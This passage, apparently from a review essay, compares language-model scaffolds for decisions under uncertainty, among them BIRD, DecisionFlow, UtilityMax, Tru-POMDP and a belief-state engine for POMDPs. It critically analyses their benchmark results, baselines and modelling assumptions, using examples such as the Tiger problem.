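Feng and colleagues designed BIRD because models are poor at stating numerical probabilities but quite good at naming the things a probability depends on. In one example, the question is whether a six-foot or a one-foot cord lets someone move around more freely while charging a phone. For each answer, the model writes ten sentences describing situations that would make that answer more likely. It then condenses the sentences into factors with possible values, such as whether the charger is portable, and judges which answer each value supports. The program discards factors that support neither answer.

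To get numbers, the program draws 128 complete cases at random, each with one value for every factor. The model labels the likelihood of an outcome in each case with one of seven phrases, from "very unlikely" (which the program reads as 0%) to "very likely" (100%). The program then looks for a number pⱼ for each factor value such that this formula reproduces the labels as closely as possible:

P(outcome | f₁, …, f_N) = Πpⱼ / (Πpⱼ + Π(1 − pⱼ))

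Each pⱼ starts at 0.75 if the value supports the outcome, 0.25 if it supports the opposite and 0.5 if it is neutral. The fitting procedure penalises moving pⱼ across 0.5. Two supporting factors at 0.75 give a combined probability of 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9, while a supporting factor at 0.75 and an opposing one at 0.25 give 0.5.

The model then decides which factor values the description of the actual case implies. If the description doesn't imply a value for a factor, the program treats every value as equally likely and averages over them. For example, if one factor is known to favour the outcome and a second is unknown, the probability of the outcome is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. Like DeLLMa, BIRD therefore averages over possible states of the world, but it averages probabilities rather than utilities.

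BIRD's large gain is in estimating probabilities. Feng and colleagues showed people 350 pairs of conditions that support the same outcome and asked which condition supports it more strongly, or whether the two are equal. Each system gave a probability for one condition at a time and was scored on whether its two probabilities matched the human ranking. Guessing would score 0.33. BIRD scored 0.59 with either Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, while GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting scored 0.29.

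One likely reason GPT-4 scored below guessing is that models often give the same round number to different cases. Feng and colleagues show o1 doing this with possible sites for charging stations. People judged only 12% of the pairs to be equal. When GPT-4 saw both conditions side by side and said which was stronger, without stating any probability, it scored 0.54, which removes most of BIRD's advantage.

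The fitting also adds little. With Llama 3.1, leaving each pⱼ at its starting value gave 0.57, and replacing the formula with the share of factors that support the outcome gave 0.53. Most of the improvement comes from listing the factors and checking each case against them. The test covers only the order of the probabilities, so a system could do well on it and still be badly calibrated. Feng and colleagues chose this test because their seven annotators couldn't agree on absolute probabilities in a pilot study.

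The results on decisions are much closer. In these tests, the system picks the more likely of two outcomes, and the baseline is chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency. TODAY tests reasoning about the order of events, PLASMA tests planning, and Common2Sense tests everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Llama 2, BIRD | Llama 2, chain of thought | Llama 3.1, BIRD | Llama 3.1, chain of thought |
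|---|---|---|---|---|
| TODAY | 73.9% | 71.5% | 74.3% | 72.6% |
| PLASMA | 74.0% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| Common2Sense | 89.0% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

These figures exclude all cases where BIRD couldn't match the description to any factor. With Llama 3.1, that was 34% of the cases in TODAY, 19% in PLASMA and 27% in Common2Sense. Feng and colleagues reasonably point out that a user could fall back on chain of thought for those cases, but this would shrink the overall advantage with Llama 3.1 to a little over one point on each benchmark. In a sample of the cases where BIRD failed and chain of thought succeeded with Llama 2, incomplete factors caused 57% of the errors, faulty matching of descriptions to factors caused 30%, and the probability calculation caused only 13%.

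A large gain in estimation can produce only a small gain in decisions because the choice here changes only when a probability crosses 50%. BIRD's finer probabilities might help more in decisions with unequal stakes, which these tests don't include.

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent system of this kind that drops two of BIRD's simplifications. It learns the numbers behind the verbal likelihoods instead of fixing them in advance, and its sampling preserves dependencies between factors. Across five datasets, the scaffold with Qwen-3-32B reached 78.6%, against 77.9% for GPT-5.2 and 68.1% for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. This suggests that a scaffold can bring a 32-billion-parameter model level with GPT-5.2, but because the comparison is between complete systems, it doesn't show whether the same scaffold would improve GPT-5.2.

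### Adding attributes or multiplying them

Many decisions are hard mainly because the options differ in several respects, with uncertainty a secondary problem. DecisionFlow and UtilityMax address this by breaking each option into parts and combining the parts with a formula.

In DecisionFlow, the model first lists the attributes of each option, such as a patient's condition and chance of survival. It gives each attribute a weight between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the goal, and the procedure drops attributes whose weight is below a cut-off. The model then scores the options on the remaining attributes, and the total for option i is

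O(aᵢ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × rᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight and rᵢⱼ is the score. The option with the highest total wins. Chen and colleagues describe this total as an expected utility, but the formula has no states and no average over them. It is multi-attribute scoring, the method people use when they rate flats on rent, size and distance from work and add up the points. Uncertainty can enter only through the attributes themselves, for example as a low score for survival.

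In one of their worked cases, a paramedic at the site of a bombing can save either a young woman with severe injuries or the suspected bomber, who has stopped breathing but would recover quickly. The instruction is to maximise the number of lives saved. The model gives the woman 0.6 for the urgency of her condition and 0.1 for her chance of survival, and it gives the bomber 0.9 for both. The weighted totals are 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.625 for the woman and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 for the bomber, so the paramedic should treat the bomber.

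That answer fits the instruction, but the formula would rank the wrong patient first in a slightly different pair. With the same weights, someone in the most critical condition (1.0) with no chance of survival (0) would score 0.9 and rank above the woman, although treating that person would save nobody. An expected-utility calculation would multiply the value of saving a patient by the chance of survival, so this patient would score zero.

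Marom advises the person who writes the formula to sort the conditions into gates, which are multiplied, and quality contributors, which are added. A gate is a condition whose failure should rule an option out, while a quality contributor only makes an option better. If survival is a gate in the triage example, the woman scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the bomber scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the hopeless case scores 0.

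Marom also recommends variables that describe observable events. "The candidate remains employed after six months" is better than "the candidate is a good fit", because training data is likely to describe observable events more consistently. Multiplying the model's estimates for the variables gives a correct expected utility only if the variables are independent for a given answer, or if each estimate assumes that the conditions it depends on hold.

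The model does the arithmetic in both UtilityMax and the DecisionFlow prompt for triage. The triage prompt gives it the formula, and it returns its reasoning and choice. In one of the errors that Chen and colleagues published, the model calculated 1.26 for one strategy and 1.17 for another, then recommended the second. A program that picked the larger number would have prevented this error.

### Fruit, patients and films

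Chen and colleagues tested DecisionFlow on the farming and stock problems from DeLLMa. Each cell below gives accuracy on farming and then on stocks.

| Model | Zero-shot | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | DecisionFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 / 60.0 | 32.5 / 53.3 | 56.7 / 56.7 | 72.2 / 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3 / 31.7 | 46.7 / 28.3 | 55.0 / 52.5 | 55.0 / 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.2 / 20.8 | 43.3 / 19.2 | 29.2 / 20.0 | 70.8 / 68.8 |
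| GPT-4 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 38.3 / 23.3 | 27.5 / 25.8 | 74.5 / 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 / 26.7 | 56.7 / 24.2 | 48.3 / 27.5 | 76.7 / 64.7 |

Some of the baseline figures in the DecisionFlow paper are unreliable. In the main results, the zero-shot and chain-of-thought rows for Qwen2.5 14B are identical in every column, which must be a copying error. A later version of the paper repeats it. The zero-shot figures above for that model therefore come from the appendix, which breaks the results down by number of options. For GPT-4o with chain of thought on farming, the appendix gives 31.7%, while the main results give 56.7%. These problems don't affect the GPT-4 row, where DecisionFlow beats zero-shot prompting by 47 points on farming and 38 on stocks.

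With GPT-4, DecisionFlow is also about four points ahead of DeLLMa on each set (roughly four or five problems out of 120). DeLLMa's results seem to vary by about that much between runs, so it is hard to tell which method is better. The small effect of model choice is more striking. With DecisionFlow, Llama 3.1 8B averages 72.4% over the two sets and GPT-4o averages 70.7%, even though Llama is by far the weaker model. If the scaffold worked by drawing out a model's knowledge of fruit prices, GPT-4o should have done better.

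The relevance cut-off has a large effect on the farming problems. With GPT-4o, DecisionFlow scores 76.7% when it keeps the three most important attributes of each fruit, 52.5% when it keeps two, 45.8% when it keeps one and 59.2% when it keeps them all. A plain zero-shot prompt scores 50.8%. The headline result uses the three-attribute setting, but Chen and colleagues report all four settings on the same problems as their main results and mention no separate problems for choosing between them. If they picked the setting by its score, the headline figure overstates what a user would get on new problems. On stocks the cut-off hardly matters. The pipeline scores 60.8% there with neither scoring nor filtering, compared with 26.7% for zero-shot prompting, so most of the gain must come from the remaining steps, in which the model sets out the facts about each share in a common format and works through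 an objective.

DecisionFlow's other test uses 200 military medical triage scenarios to measure whether a model can apply values that someone else has specified. Each scenario has a target attribute, such as moral desert, fairness or risk aversion, which can be set high or low. With high moral desert, a medic who can save only one person from a collapsing building should choose an injured rescue worker over an injured looter. With low moral desert, the medic should ignore how each person was hurt and choose based on medical urgency. "High" accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the option that fits the high target, and "low" accuracy is the same for the low target.

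With zero-shot prompting, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on high targets and 14.5% on low ones. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model ignored the target when choosing between two options. They also match the scores that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere for GPT-4o with no target in the prompt, so this row could be another copying error. DecisionFlow lowered GPT-4's accuracy on high targets to 77.7% and raised it on low targets to 55.3%, for an average of 66.5%. The scaffold made GPT-4 much more responsive to instructions that went against its default, but less accurate when the default was already right. GPT-4o improved on both targets, from 89.0% on high and 49.5% on low with self-consistency, its best baseline, to 90.5% and 68.0% with DecisionFlow.

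The researchers gave different stages of the triage task to different models to see which stage needs a strong one. They conclude that gathering information is fundamental, but their figures suggest that the later stages matter more. The average was 68.4% when Qwen2.5 7B did every stage, and 76.5% when GPT-4o took over the scoring and the choice. Letting GPT-4o extract the information as well added less than three points. Three human annotators who checked the steps also found the most mistakes in the weighting and scoring. DecisionFlow writes out these judgments, but their quality still depends on the model.

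Good triage scores are weak evidence that a model maximises expected utility. One of the targets, low risk aversion, explicitly allows an option with a lower expected value if its best outcome is better. A model that always maximised expected value would get some of those scenarios wrong.

Marom tested UtilityMax on film recommendations with more recent models. The model saw a user's ratings of 100 films and had to recommend ten of the next 50 that the user had watched. A recommendation counted as correct if the film was both a comedy and a romance and the user had given it at least four stars out of five. The formula multiplied the expected rating by the probability that the film is a comedy and by the probability that it is a romance. The basic prompt described a user in the mood for comedy and romance films, and the stricter prompt added that the user wanted nothing outside those genres.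 Each cell gives the share of the ten films that were correct, followed by NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for correct films near the top of the list.

| Model | Basic prompt | Stricter prompt | UtilityMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.418 / 0.570 | 0.421 / 0.559 | 0.471 / 0.664 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.532 / 0.739 | 0.518 / 0.712 | 0.578 / 0.788 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.417 / 0.575 | 0.449 / 0.601 | 0.496 / 0.667 |

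UtilityMax averaged about half a correct film more per list of ten than the better of the two plain prompts. This gain is useful because some users may have had only five qualifying films. Marom ran 20 queries for each of 20 users, and the differences in NDCG are statistically significant for all three models (p < 0.01).

The plain prompts are a weak comparison, though. In both the basic and stricter versions, "comedy and romance movies" can mean films that are both, or some comedies and some romances, and only films that are both earn credit. UtilityMax removes this ambiguity by multiplying the two probabilities, but a plain English sentence could remove it too. Marom didn't test a prompt that asked for films that are both comedies and romances and that the user would rate four or higher, or one that had the model assess every candidate without a formula. He attributes the gain to formal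 specification, but these results don't show whether it came from that or from a clearer request.

The formula also doesn't quite fit the task. A film counts only if its rating is at least four, so the expected utility should use the probability of such a rating. Marom's own advice on defining variables includes almost this example. If film A is certain to get three stars and film B is equally likely to get one star or five, both have an expected rating of 3, but only film B could count.

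He adds that a model with poorly calibrated estimates might do worse with UtilityMax than with a plain prompt. All three models he tested were strong, so his experiment doesn't show how poor the calibration would have to be for that to happen.

### Expected utility or orderly comparison?

Of these four designs, only UtilityMax calculates an expected utility in the usual sense, and it was tested against the weakest baselines. The other three leave out states, utilities or both, yet improve on direct prompting in at least some tests. RaDAgent uses only comparisons, and choosing by them put it ahead of other search methods. DecisionFlow does about as well as DeLLMa on DeLLMa's own problems without generating any possible futures, and DeLLMa itself did only slightly worse when equal probabilities replaced its forecasts. These two results make it unlikely that weighting outcomes by their probability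 produced most of the gains.

Structured comparison explains more of the results. Feng and colleagues show this most clearly: GPT-4's score rose from 0.29 to 0.54 when they showed it two conditions together. BIRD judges one case at a time, but it checks every case against the same list of factors, which makes the judgments comparable. DecisionFlow and UtilityMax also have the model assess each option by the same criteria. A model that answers directly can cite one crop's yield and another's price without comparing the crops on either.

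These experiments are a weak test of expected utility, however. Solving the Game of 24 counts as 1 and failing counts as 0, a film is either a hit or a miss, and a near miss on the farming problems lowers accuracy as much as a disastrous choice. With payoffs like these, a good ranking is enough. Ranking and expected utility differ when one failure is much worse than another, as for the farmer who would lose the farm if avocados failed, but the tests of these four designs don't focus on such choices.

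## The case for handing beliefs to a planner

In the farming example, the farmer had to choose using only the information already available. With a 0.6 chance of a good year, the best option was avocados, with an expected value of 68. If the farmer could first buy a forecast that is always right, they would plant avocados in good years and apples in bad ones, for an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84, so the forecast is worth up to 16. A scaffold that scores each option by its immediate result would never recommend buying the forecast, because its only immediate result is its cost.

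A planner scores an action together with the choices that will follow, so it can recommend an action whose value depends on those later choices. The argument for planners is that language models are good at suggesting what might be true, but unreliable at tracking evidence over many steps and working out where each move leads. Algorithms for both jobs have existed for decades. Tang and colleagues use them for both, while Chattopadhayay and Halder use one only for tracking the evidence.

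### What a second reading is worth

Chattopadhayay and Halder test their system on the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the treasure door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also listen, which uses up 1 point and gives a reading of the tiger's position that is right 85% of the time.

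The player's belief state is the probability of each position, and Bayes' rule updates it. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state s′ after action a, using T, the probability that a turns state s into s′. Multiplying by Z, the probability of observing o if the state is now s′, favours the states that fit the observation. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

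Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities unchanged. The player starts at 0.5 for each door. If the first reading is "left", the two products are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, which gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. After a second "left", the products are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the probability rises to 0.97. A "left" and a "right" cancel out, so the probability depends only on the difference between the number of "left" and "right" readings.

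| Lead of one reading over the other | Probability of the likelier position | Expected value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

These values leave out the penalty for listening. Someone who acts on the first reading wins 85% of the time but loses 6.5 per game on average. Opening a door has a positive expected value only when the probability of winning exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91.

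A rule that compares immediate rewards can reach this point without any planning. At 0.85 it selects listening, since losing 1 is better than losing 6.5, and at 0.97 it selects opening the door, which is worth 6.7. But listening a third time is better than opening. The chance that the third reading agrees is 83%, and opening is then worth 9.4. If it disagrees, the player is back at 0.85 and can keep listening, which is worth about 5. Listening a third time is therefore worth 0.83 × 9.4 + 0.17 × 5 − 1, or about 7.6. To find this out, the player has to work through what would happen after each possible reading.

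The Bellman equation does this for any POMDP:

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ × Σₒ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ]

V(b) is the value of holding belief b and choosing well from then on. The first term, r(b, a), is the expected immediate reward, which is the expected-utility formula again. The second term averages the value of the next belief over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Solving the equation exactly takes too long for all but small problems, so practical planners sample possible futures and search a limited number of steps ahead.

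### Guessing what is in the cupboards

Unlike in the Tiger problem, nobody can list every possible state of a kitchen. Tang and colleagues designed Tru-POMDP for a household robot that gets vague instructions, such as preparing the kitchen for a party, when many of the objects it needs are out of sight.

GPT-4.1 proposes up to three weighted sets of objects that might satisfy the instruction and names a destination for every object. For each object that isn't in view, it then suggests up to three closed places where the object might be, again with weights. A complete hypothesis about what the owner wants and where things are consists of one set and one location for each object in it. The program multiplies the weights to get its probability.

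When the robot opens a cupboard, Tru-POMDP deletes every hypothesis that the contents contradict. If the remaining hypotheses have a total weight of at least 0.3, it keeps using them. Otherwise it asks GPT-4.1 for new ones based on the history so far, and gives them the weight of the deleted ones. Suppose it gave the crisps a probability of 0.8 of being in the pantry and 0.2 of being in a drawer, and the pantry turns out to be empty. Bayes' rule would raise the drawer's probability to 1. Tru-POMDP instead leaves it at 0.2 and gives 0.8 to the new guesses, which is sensible when the original list was probably incomplete.

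A planner called DESPOT then chooses the next action. It samples 30 scenarios from the belief and searches up to 20 steps ahead. Handling an object carries a penalty of 5 and moving a penalty of up to 27, while completing part of the task earns a reward of 200 and finishing earns another 200. Opening a drawer brings a penalty and no immediate reward, so the planner does it only when the drawer is likely enough to contain a needed object. To estimate what happens beyond the search, the planner follows a simple fixed policy that OpenAI's o1 wrote once as ordinary code, so the search needs no calls to a language model.

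Tang and colleagues tested this on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, which had up to 29 closed storage areas. The easy tasks involved two target objects, the medium ones three and the hard ones four to eight. Each method had 25 to 35 steps, depending on difficulty, and ten minutes of planning time. GPT-4.1 planned directly in two of the baselines: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which was also a baseline for RaDAgent. With three or more unknown target objects, both succeeded less than 20% of the time. Adding a description of the task and the permitted actions to their prompts raised their success rates to about 40%. Tru-POMDP had higher success rates and rewards than all four versions of these baselines, and it used the fewest tokens.

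The fifth baseline, LLM-MCTS, also combines a language model with a search, but it calls the model repeatedly during the search and ran out of time on every task. The timeouts show that this design is slow, but they don't measure how good its decisions are.

The jump from under 20% to about 40% shows that the direct baselines depended heavily on their prompts, so better prompts might have closed more of the gap. Some of Tru-POMDP's advantage may also come from better feedback. Its prompt lists the objects already in the right place and the arrangements that have failed. The baselines may not have received those lists, since the only feedback described in the published prompt for the improved baselines is that a request to continue means the task isn't finished. GPT-4o helped create the tasks, including where objects were hidden, so GPT-4.1 could probably guess those locations more easily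 than it could in a real kitchen. This would have helped all the methods, but Tru-POMDP's design relies most on good guesses.

The ablations give stronger evidence for the planner, because they keep most of the system the same. Tang and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keep only the likeliest hypothesis | Much worse; the planner couldn't recover from a wrong guess |
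| Ask for all hypotheses in one flat list | Worse than keeping a single hypothesis |
| Generate a new belief at every step | Worse on hard tasks; up to three times the planning time |
| Replace o1's policy with random moves | Much worse |
| Give the belief to GPT-4.1 and let it choose | Lowest success rate and reward of all |

The last row is the most direct evidence on whether the model or the planner should choose. GPT-4.1 received the same kind of belief as the planner and did worse than every other variant. The first row need not conflict with the DeLLMa finding that replacing the forecast with equal probabilities hardly mattered to GPT-4, because keeping a single hypothesis removes the alternatives altogether. Tang and colleagues didn't try giving all the hypotheses equal weight, so the benefit may come from having several possibilities to check, whatever their exact probabilities.

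The robot in these tests sees the contents of an open cupboard without error, and its actions always succeed. It never has to decide whether to trust a reading, which is the difficulty in the Tiger problem.

### An exact belief, with the language model choosing

In the Belief-State Engine, a program tracks the belief and the language model chooses. This is almost the arrangement that did worst in Tang and colleagues' ablation. The language model never sees the history of actions and observations.

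Hiding the history is deliberate. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the best policy based on the belief state alone is as good as the best policy based on the full history, so a model that chooses well loses nothing without it. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the language model chooses well from a given belief, which is an empirical question.

They compared the engine with two other uses of GPT-4o. The reactive version receives only the latest observation. The verbal tracker writes a summary of its belief at each step and receives that summary at the next. Besides Tiger, the tests included a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or hardened, which makes 2⁶ = 64 states. The reward is 20 for a successful attack on a machine, −5 for a failed one, and −0.5 for a scan, which gives a noisy reading. They ran each method for 40 episodes of each task.

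| | Reactive | Verbal tracker | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: episodes won | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Tiger: average number of listens | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Tiger: mean return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |
| Tiger: tokens per episode | 459 | 249 | 1,270 |
| Network: mean return | −5.4 | 7.9 | −2.8 |
| Network: 95% interval | −17.4 to 7.0 | −5.2 to 21.1 | −16.0 to 10.7 |

On Tiger, both baselines opened a door after the first reading in every episode. The engine led GPT-4o to listen further, which is the right behaviour at 0.85. The difference in results is less clear. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the engine's return is the only one whose confidence interval excludes zero, but their table gives that interval as −4.4 to 8.2. When they ran the same configuration again for the ablations, it won 21 of 25 episodes, with a mean return of −9.2. The main run had only two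 losses in 40 episodes, and its first 25 used the same random seeds as the ablation run, so at least two of the four ablation losses must come from GPT-4o choosing differently the second time.

The comparison also gives the engine an advantage unrelated to tracking beliefs. Neither baseline prompt states that the sensor is right 85% of the time, while the engine uses that figure to calculate its probabilities. GPT-4o may know it anyway, since the prompts name the Tiger POMDP and 85% is the usual value. But a player who doesn't know that a sensor makes mistakes has no reason to listen again. A fairer baseline would give GPT-4o the sensor's accuracy and let it update the probabilities itself.

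The verbal tracker is meant to show whether a belief stated in words is enough. The evaluation recorded the tracker's belief on Tiger as an even chance, although the tracker acted on the first reading every time. Since the evaluation also records an even chance whenever it can't parse a belief, this is probably a parsing failure, and the tracker's calibration scores on Tiger mean little.

On the network, the return intervals overlap so much that the order of the three methods could be chance. The paper's description of the environment suggests one reason the engine did poorly. The POMDP treats every action except a scan as uninformative, so a failed attack leaves the engine's belief unchanged. If a machine has a 0.5 chance of being vulnerable, the engine values attacking it at 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, even after an attack on it has failed. GPT-4o can't correct for this because the engine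 doesn't pass it the history. The reported success rate of 13.6% implies roughly 18 attacks per episode to break into an average of 2.5 of the six machines. The reactive version wasted about as many attacks, so the flaw doesn't explain the order of the methods, but it means that the engine's "exact" belief omitted failed attacks, which are some of the most useful evidence.

The experiments don't support everything in the abstract, which lists six baselines and ten ablations, reports better returns in both environments, and describes a replication on an open-weights model. Chattopadhayay and Halder explain in the paper that their budget didn't cover the full plan. They ran only two of the baselines, the reactive model and the verbal tracker, and three of the ablations. They didn't run the replication. The untested baselines include chain-of-thought prompting and both classical planners.

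The missing comparisons with planners matter most, because they would show whether the language model contributes anything. In Tiger, the engine prompts GPT-4o to maximise the expected immediate reward. Given the probabilities and rewards, a one-line program could do that by opening a door when the probability that it is safe exceeds 0.9 and listening otherwise. It would win about 97% of games, at least matching GPT-4o's 38 out of 40. A language model might be more useful where the actions are hard to list or the goal is hard to write as a formula, but neither test involved such a problem.

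### Beliefs kept in words

Many systems have the language model keep its own belief as text. *PABU* (2026), for instance, replaces the growing history with a short written belief, as the engine does with a numerical one. It trains one language model both to update this text and to choose actions, because in practice nobody knows the rules of the environment or the ideal way to summarise a history.

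*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* deals with a harder case, in which the model's assumptions about its own actions are wrong. In one task, a robot arm always ends up a fixed distance from where the model sends it. The paper's system, InfoSeeker, first has the language model plan tests, such as moving the arm to several positions and checking where it lands. The model then summarises the results in text and plans the task itself. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

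The table shows success rates on the altered tasks, each next to the best of four baselines in which the model also plans directly but doesn't run tests first.

| Altered task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker / best baseline | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker / best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a constant offset | 80% / 6% | 22% / 12% |
| Robot with reversed controls | 46% / 18% | 44% / 8% |
| Paint mixing, dirty container | 80% / 60% | 78% / 76% |
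| Paint mixing, wrong labels | 14% / 6% | 36% / 10% |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 62% / 22% | 34% / 20% |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34% / 36% | 26% / 50% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points matches the first task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on that task is 10 points, and on the last task InfoSeeker is 24 points behind. InfoSeeker is still ahead in ten of the twelve comparisons, and a better prompt doesn't seem to explain this. On the single-stack task, the researchers gave the baselines the same warning about uncertainty that InfoSeeker receives, and the best baseline reached 28%, against 62% for InfoSeeker. Telling the models that some information was missing wasn't enough to make them look for it, but they could use it once the procedure made them collect it.

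This weakens the case for a planner somewhat. A planner's main advantage is that it identifies when information is worth gathering, and a fixed routine of testing before acting provides some of that benefit without a planner. But the routine tests even when testing is unnecessary, which may be why InfoSeeker gains little or nothing on some tasks. The routine also has no rule for when to stop testing.

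A planner isn't enough either, if the language model gives it a single guess instead of a belief. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared language models that write a plan directly with ones that describe the problem in a formal planning language and pass it to a classical solver. The solver accepts only facts, not probabilities. Each approach had a conservative version, which uses only what it has observed, and an aggressive version, which fills in unknown facts and plans all the way to the goal. In one domain, the agent looks for a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. In the other, it moves household objects between rooms.

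The conservative and aggressive versions succeeded about equally often, but in the coin task the aggressive versions had far more failed attempts. Without hints about the layout, they made only a few fewer model calls than the conservative versions. With accurate hints, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, the aggressive versions needed about 40% fewer calls. In the household tasks, the versions that used the solver had many more failed attempts than those that planned directly. In the coin task, some errors came from the solver's problem files, which put the agent in the wrong room.

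Huang and colleagues also found that models writing for the solver treated the hints almost as facts, and relied more heavily on the more likely connections. If a plan needs three independent connections that each hold 83% of the time, it works only 57% of the time. That can be a reasonable gamble here, because a wrong guess only leads to one rejected move and the agent can try again. Treating a likely guess as a fact would be a mistake in the Tiger problem, where acting on an 85% reading loses money on average. A solver that accepts only facts can't distinguish these cases, but a POMDP planner can, because it takes into account how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

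### When the environment is not as described

A planner's calculations apply to the environment its designers described, so the case for planners depends on that description being right. Huang and colleagues point out that standard POMDP solvers need a complete model specified by hand. Vatsa and Eiers estimate part of their model from conversation logs, and Tang and colleagues have a language model fill in the unknown objects and goals, but the planner still plans as if the resulting model were correct.

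A small error can reverse a decision. Suppose the sensor in the Tiger problem is right only 70% of the time, but the program is set to 85%. After two agreeing readings, the program reports a probability of 0.97 that the tiger is behind the indicated door and an expected gain of 6.7 from opening the other one. The true probability is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and opening the door loses about 7 on average. The update and the choice would both be correct for an 85% sensor, and two agreeing readings would not reveal the mistake. The same thing happens if the sensor is right 85% of the time but tends to repeat its errors, because the formula treats the readings as independent and so gives the second one too much weight.

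Chattopadhayay and Halder accept that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong. Their program flags any observation that is impossible under the model, but a sensor with 70% accuracy produces no such observation. They suggest treating the uncertain parts of the model as additional unknowns, so that the program would learn the sensor's accuracy as it ran. This makes the belief state much larger and covers only the errors that someone thought to include.

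The robot arm shows the problem with unforeseen errors. A planner could easily handle the offset if it were one of the planner's hidden states. Otherwise the offset has a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, however often the arm misses. InfoSeeker's language model can guess that the controller is faulty after a few misses, although its summaries of the evidence are sometimes misleading.

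Tru-POMDP uses a language model in a similar way, to generate new hypotheses when the old ones fail. This works for hidden objects, because the robot can easily check a guess by looking inside the cupboard. A wrong guess about what the owner wants is harder to catch, because looking in the cupboards can't reveal it. The mistake becomes apparent only after the robot has finished the arrangement.

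## The case for asking a capable model directly

Like a planner, a scaffold for single decisions can use only the information its designers built it to handle. DeLLMa fixes its list of unknown factors before it compares anything, treats the factors as independent, and passes only the ranking of the imagined futures to the program that chooses. A model that answers directly has none of these restrictions. It can use the whole report and weigh everything at once, including how one fact changes the meaning of another.

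Wrongly assuming that variables are independent can be enough to distort a decision badly. Suppose a crop's price and yield can each rise or fall by 20%, and a poor harvest always raises the price while a good one lowers it. Revenue is then 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its current level either way, so the crop is very safe. A program that draws price and yield independently produces four equally likely results: 1.44, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.64. Their average of 1.00 is nearly right, but the lowest result suggests the crop could lose more than a third of its revenue. A farmer with a loan to repay might therefore reject it, and drawing more samples wouldn't correct the mistake. A model with knowledge of fruit markets could avoid the mistake by noting that price and yield move in opposite directions.

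Splitting a decision into stages also loses information, because each stage may receive only the previous stage's output. Chen and colleagues list this among DecisionFlow's limitations, and their published errors show how it happens. In one triage case, the instruction was to favour patients already receiving care. One patient was ready for surgery and the other had just arrived. The extraction step recorded causes of injury and medical conditions but left out who was already being treated. A farming case gave apple production as 3% above the previous year and 5% below the year before that. The model predicted a 2% fall in yield, apparently by adding the two figures.

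Such losses matter more as models improve. A better model should make fewer mistakes when asked directly, but the independence assumption remains just as wrong, so a fixed procedure may eventually cause more errors than it prevents. DecisionFlow may limit stronger models in this way on the farming and stock problems, where Llama 3.1 8B and the much stronger GPT-4o average about the same with it. It doesn't appear to do so in medical triage, where GPT-4o averages 79% with DecisionFlow and Llama averages 64%.

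But scaffolds can improve too. Liu and colleagues describe their version of DeLLMa as a simple first implementation, and a better forecaster would fit into the same design. So the argument shows only that a particular scaffold, rather than scaffolds in general, might become useless, and we need experiments to find out when.

### A reasoning model that lost

In the first experiment of this kind, direct prompting did worse than the scaffold. In 2024, Liu and colleagues gave o1-preview the zero-shot prompt, and it chose the best fruit in 40 of the 120 farming problems (33.3%) and the best stock in 42 of the 120 stock problems (35.0%). GPT-4 with DeLLMa chose the best option in 88 (73.3%) and 77 (64.2%), respectively. The costs were similar, at $0.21 per decision for o1-preview and $0.09 to $0.37 for DeLLMa.

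Liu and colleagues conclude that general reasoning isn't enough for decisions under uncertainty, although it had brought large gains on problems with definite answers. Their figures weaken the case for replacing scaffolds with reasoning. When asked directly, GPT-4 got 33 problems right on each set, and o1-preview got only seven more on farming and nine more on stocks. Guessing would have got about 30% right.

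The comparison was a little uneven, though, because o1-preview was an early reasoning model with a single plain prompt, while DeLLMa ran at its best setting. The problems may also have contained too little information for reasoning to help much. For each share, the stock prompt includes 24 monthly prices and the current price, but no news. If past prices don't help predict which share will do best next month, even a good reasoner should score close to guessing, and DeLLMa's 64.2% is the result that needs explaining.

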